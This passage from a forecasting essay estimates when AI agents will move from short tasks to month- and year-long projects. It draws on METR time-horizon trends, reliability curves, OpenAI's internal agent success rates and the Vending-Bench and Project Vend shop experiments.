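A few extra years of AI research would also add less to the economy than the table suggests. In the hypothetical, the research makes short-task AI better and cheaper but doesn't extend it to long tasks. Cheaper AI brings the economy closer to its ceiling but doesn't raise that ceiling, and most of the gain from cheaper AI comes by the time AI costs a tenth as much as people.

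## Judging how long AI would stay limited to short tasks

The ceilings calculated so far apply to an economy that has finished adjusting to short-task AI. If short-task AI doubled output at a steady growth rate over 25 years, output would be about 6% higher after two years and 15% higher after five. If AI learned to run long projects within those five years, most of the gain from short tasks would arrive after AI was no longer limited to them.

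### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons give the longest record of how quickly AI is moving to longer tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

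The doubling time depends on where one starts counting. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) get 129 days since 2023 from METR's public data. Most people now quote about four months, but some still use the older figure of seven. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

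METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against the time people need for each task, which works only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. There are few longer tasks, and the human times for many of those are guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

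The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty for AI barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI could complete up to early 2025 came from crossing this easier range, but the growth since then did not.

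### What higher reliability costs

GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. For Mythos Preview the 80% figure is about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is a quarter of 16. If the gap is fourfold, METR's curve takes a simple form. A model with a 50% horizon of *h* hours succeeds on tasks that take people *t* hours with probability *p*, where

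$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{h}{t}$$

With a 16-hour horizon, the model would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, 90% on tasks of an hour and three quarters, and 99% on ten-minute tasks. The last figure relies on extrapolating the curve far beyond the range METR considers reliable.

METR finds that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing at similar rates for 50% and 80% success, so the gap between the two is not closing on its benchmark. A firm that needs 80% success rather than 50% must wait two more doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Retrying failed tasks is only a partial substitute for waiting. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

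### From 16 hours to a year

METR treated a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a rough threshold for economically transformative AI. AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the choice. An AI that beat most knowledgeable people given a month to work could write large programs and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so such an AI might pick up a company's unwritten context as a person does.

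Getting from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings, and getting to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The table counts from May 2026 and also includes two cases in which the pace changes.

| Time per doubling | A work-month (167 hours) | A work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months: March 2027 | 20 months: January 2028 |
| Four months | 14 months: July 2027 | 28 months: September 2028 |
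| Seven months | 24 months: May 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| Four months, then each a tenth shorter than the last | 12 months: May 2027 | 21 months: February 2028 |
| Four months, then each a quarter longer than the last | 18 months: November 2027 | 60 months: May 2031 |

Every date in the table falls within five years, while firms typically take 20 to 30 years to absorb a new technology. If the table is even roughly right, AI will be able to do year-long projects of the kind METR tests long before most firms have reorganized around AI that does short ones.

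Choosing a different threshold changes the dates less than one might expect. When the AI Futures Project asked one forecaster what horizon on METR's tasks would match the best human programmers, his 80th percentile was 1,200 years, because he doubted that the tests resemble real work. Reaching that horizon from 16 hours would take 17 doublings, or about six years if each doubling takes four months and about ten years if each takes seven.

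A more serious weakness is that the dates rest on tasks a computer can score. A model could reach a horizon of a year on such tasks while learning nothing about decisions whose results appear a year later, such as which customers to pursue. The table therefore gives dates for long projects that tests can check. The limitation in the hypothetical concerns slow feedback and could last longer.

### Why the limitation might end soon

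Because small errors accumulate over a long chain of steps, fewer errors per step mean a longer horizon. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the chance of finishing a task without error as

$$p=e^{-LT}$$

where *T* is the number of steps (in their case, the words or parts of words that the model writes) and *L* is the error rate per step. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, the model has a 50% chance of finishing about 690 steps. If one in 2,000 goes wrong, it can do about 1,390. Halving the error rate thus doubles the horizon, without the AI learning anything specific to long tasks. The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one, reasonably close to the quarter or fifth that METR's measurements give.

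An AI that caught and fixed nine in ten of its own errors could complete tasks ten times as long, a gain that would take more than a year at the current pace of progress. METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. If so, they already have most of the skills a long project needs.

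AI Futures Project argues that each doubling of AI's time horizon should take less time than the last. People handle long projects with a limited set of general skills, such as remembering, organizing, planning and learning new skills. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires many of these, but someone who can run a year-long project needs few more to run a much longer one. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took a tenth less time than the one before, the horizon would pass every finite length within 40 months.

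The group's best-known forecasts, from April 2025, concern when AI will match the best human programmers. The median dates were October 2027 and December 2028 for two individual forecasters, and January 2032 for a forecasting company. Sceptics soon thought that events had refuted the idea of ever faster growth. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader noted that on the group's curve, the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, months later than the curve implied. That supports a fast pace, but a steady doubling every three months would have produced much the same result.

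AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up its own development. The Indian Express reports that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" at Anthropic, though people still direct the work there. Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

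### Why the limitation might last

Errors per step fall slowly if developers only make models bigger. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computation that Epoch measured, that increase would take about 23 months. Horizons have been doubling about six times as fast, so most of the growth must have come from something else.

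A likely source of the recent speed-up is training on multi-step tasks that a computer can score, which developers began to pursue seriously only around 2024. METR suggested in 2025 that this training might keep the length of tasks AI can complete growing quickly, or might give a one-time gain from picking the easiest improvements. If the gain were one-time and task length fell back to doubling every 23 months, AI would take more than six years to reach tasks that take a person a work-month, and about 13 years to reach those that take a work-year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

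Developers can't repeat the method as easily when results are slow to appear. If 10,000 copies of a model practice in parallel, the developer collects more than five billion results a year when each arrives within a minute, but only 10,000 when each takes a year, however fast the model runs. People cope with scarce feedback because they learn from few examples, which today's models do much less well. Simulators can supply more attempts, but somebody has to know how customers or rivals would react before writing one.

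Learning on the job might make up for scarce training. A product manager improves because she remembers how last year's launch went, whereas a model usually starts each assignment with the same abilities and only the notes it receives. METR says its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours, and somebody who knows the project may need much less time. Naam estimates that an expert can be as much as ten times faster. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, closing a tenfold gap would take another 13 months.

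Long tasks are also expensive. An agent that rereads all its previous work before each new step reads about 100 times as much on a task ten times as long. Agents can work from summaries instead, but summaries leave things out. Developers will pay to build agents that can do long tasks only if enough buyers want them, and Fogelson and colleagues explain why many might not. They compare two software engineers. One must check the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Since no model can be more than 100% accurate, this engineer eventually gains almost nothing from a more expensive one. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will always value a better model.

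Much early demand seems to be for short tasks. Malo and colleagues expect customers to replace narrow, self-contained software first, such as a screen recorder or a tool for merging PDF files, because they know the task and can check the result. In a McKinsey survey they cite, 32% of respondents said that their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with AI. But the companies developing AI are also customers, and they want it to do long tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest tenth of users each spent at least $23,000 a day.

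Ege Erdil, who argued with Tamay Besiroglu that full automation could cause explosive growth, wrote in a 2025 essay that such automation is probably decades away. He thinks models have improved much faster at reasoning than at common sense and acting coherently over time, skills that people underestimate because they find them easy. He also argued that AI's revenue would have to grow enormously before it approached what people earn, that investment in computing can't keep multiplying at its recent pace, and that adding automated researchers wouldn't fully substitute for the computing that experiments need.

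When Erdil wrote, the longest measured horizon was about an hour and a half. It has since grown roughly tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with slow progress toward long software tasks. His argument is stronger for the rest of the economy. It also explains how the doubling of horizons could slow without any sudden failure, because growth in spending would run out before AI had learned the hardest skills to train.

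### What happens in real research work

In November 2026, OpenAI published a test of these arguments, based on success rates for tasks its own researchers gave to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

We can draw the same kind of curve as METR's through the two figures for each month, although two points are very few. The length of task at which agents succeeded half the time would have risen from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. But agents would have become hardly more reliable on short tasks, with the length at which they succeeded 80% of the time rising only from about 13 minutes to 16.

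Naam reaches a similar conclusion using more of the data. After adjusting OpenAI's figures upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Comparable data from Google give nine minutes. Forecasts based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months to close, but Naam argues that the gap has been widening.

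As agents improved, researchers may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, firms can safely hand over a long task only if the AI usually succeeds or its failures are easy to spot. OpenAI's researchers report that assignments that seem finished often contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

The results also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), so they aren't always best at software work.

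### Work that needs judgment

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

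The designs are improving, however. METR rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Some skill at judgment may therefore carry over from training on checkable work. But one step on a rough scale isn't enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

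Outside software, METR has found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do, but from very different starting points. For work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, closing the 40- to 100-fold gap would take about two years if task length doubles every four months, and three to four years if it doubles every seven. It may take even longer, because the agents METR tested did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

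### AI in charge of a shop

Running a small business is a long project made up of easy steps. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for many simulated months. The model has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the 2025 paper, some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then drifted into irrelevant tasks and rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

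In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Claude was good at finding suppliers, but it sold goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts and lost money. In a later phase with newer models, the shop mostly stopped losing money, partly because the AI had to follow procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Employees could still persuade it to consider bad deals, and people still helped run the experiment.

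Both cases suggest that AI is getting better at staying coherent over many steps and that quick checks help a great deal, but they are weak evidence about strategy. A simulated year takes hours to run and ends in a score, so developers can train on it like any other checkable task. An office shop has captive customers, no serious rivals and an owner willing to cover its losses. A convincing test would have AI run dozens of ordinary shops for a year or more, choosing what to sell and which suppliers to trust, and compare them with similar shops run by people.

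### Signs that would tell the two cases apart

For software and other long work that tests can check, the limitation looks likely to end within a few years, though firms that need high reliability will wait longer. For decisions with slow feedback there is no measured trend to extend. AI that was excellent at building things and poor at choosing what to build could last well into the 2030s. These signs would favor one outcome or the other:

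| What to watch | If the limitation is ending | If it is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents finish 80% of the time in real research | They lengthen from minutes to hours within a year or so | They stay under an hour while benchmark horizons reach months |
| Tests of AI designed by AI | METR's staff start using them | They stay near the bar and need rewriting |
| Horizons outside software | The gap to coding narrows | Every field stays a fixed distance behind, or falls further back |
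| Cost of a finished month-long project | It falls below the cost of a person | It rises faster than the project's length |
| How often buyers check the work | Firms lengthen the interval each year | Firms spend the gains on cheaper models and keep checking |
| Businesses run by AI | They match human managers over a year without rescue | They do well in simulations and need people in real markets |

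The first sign is the easiest to follow because OpenAI and Google have begun publishing the figures, which currently favor the case where the limit to short tasks lasts. The fourth sign and the last one would be more informative about the whole economy, but nobody yet publishes either regularly.
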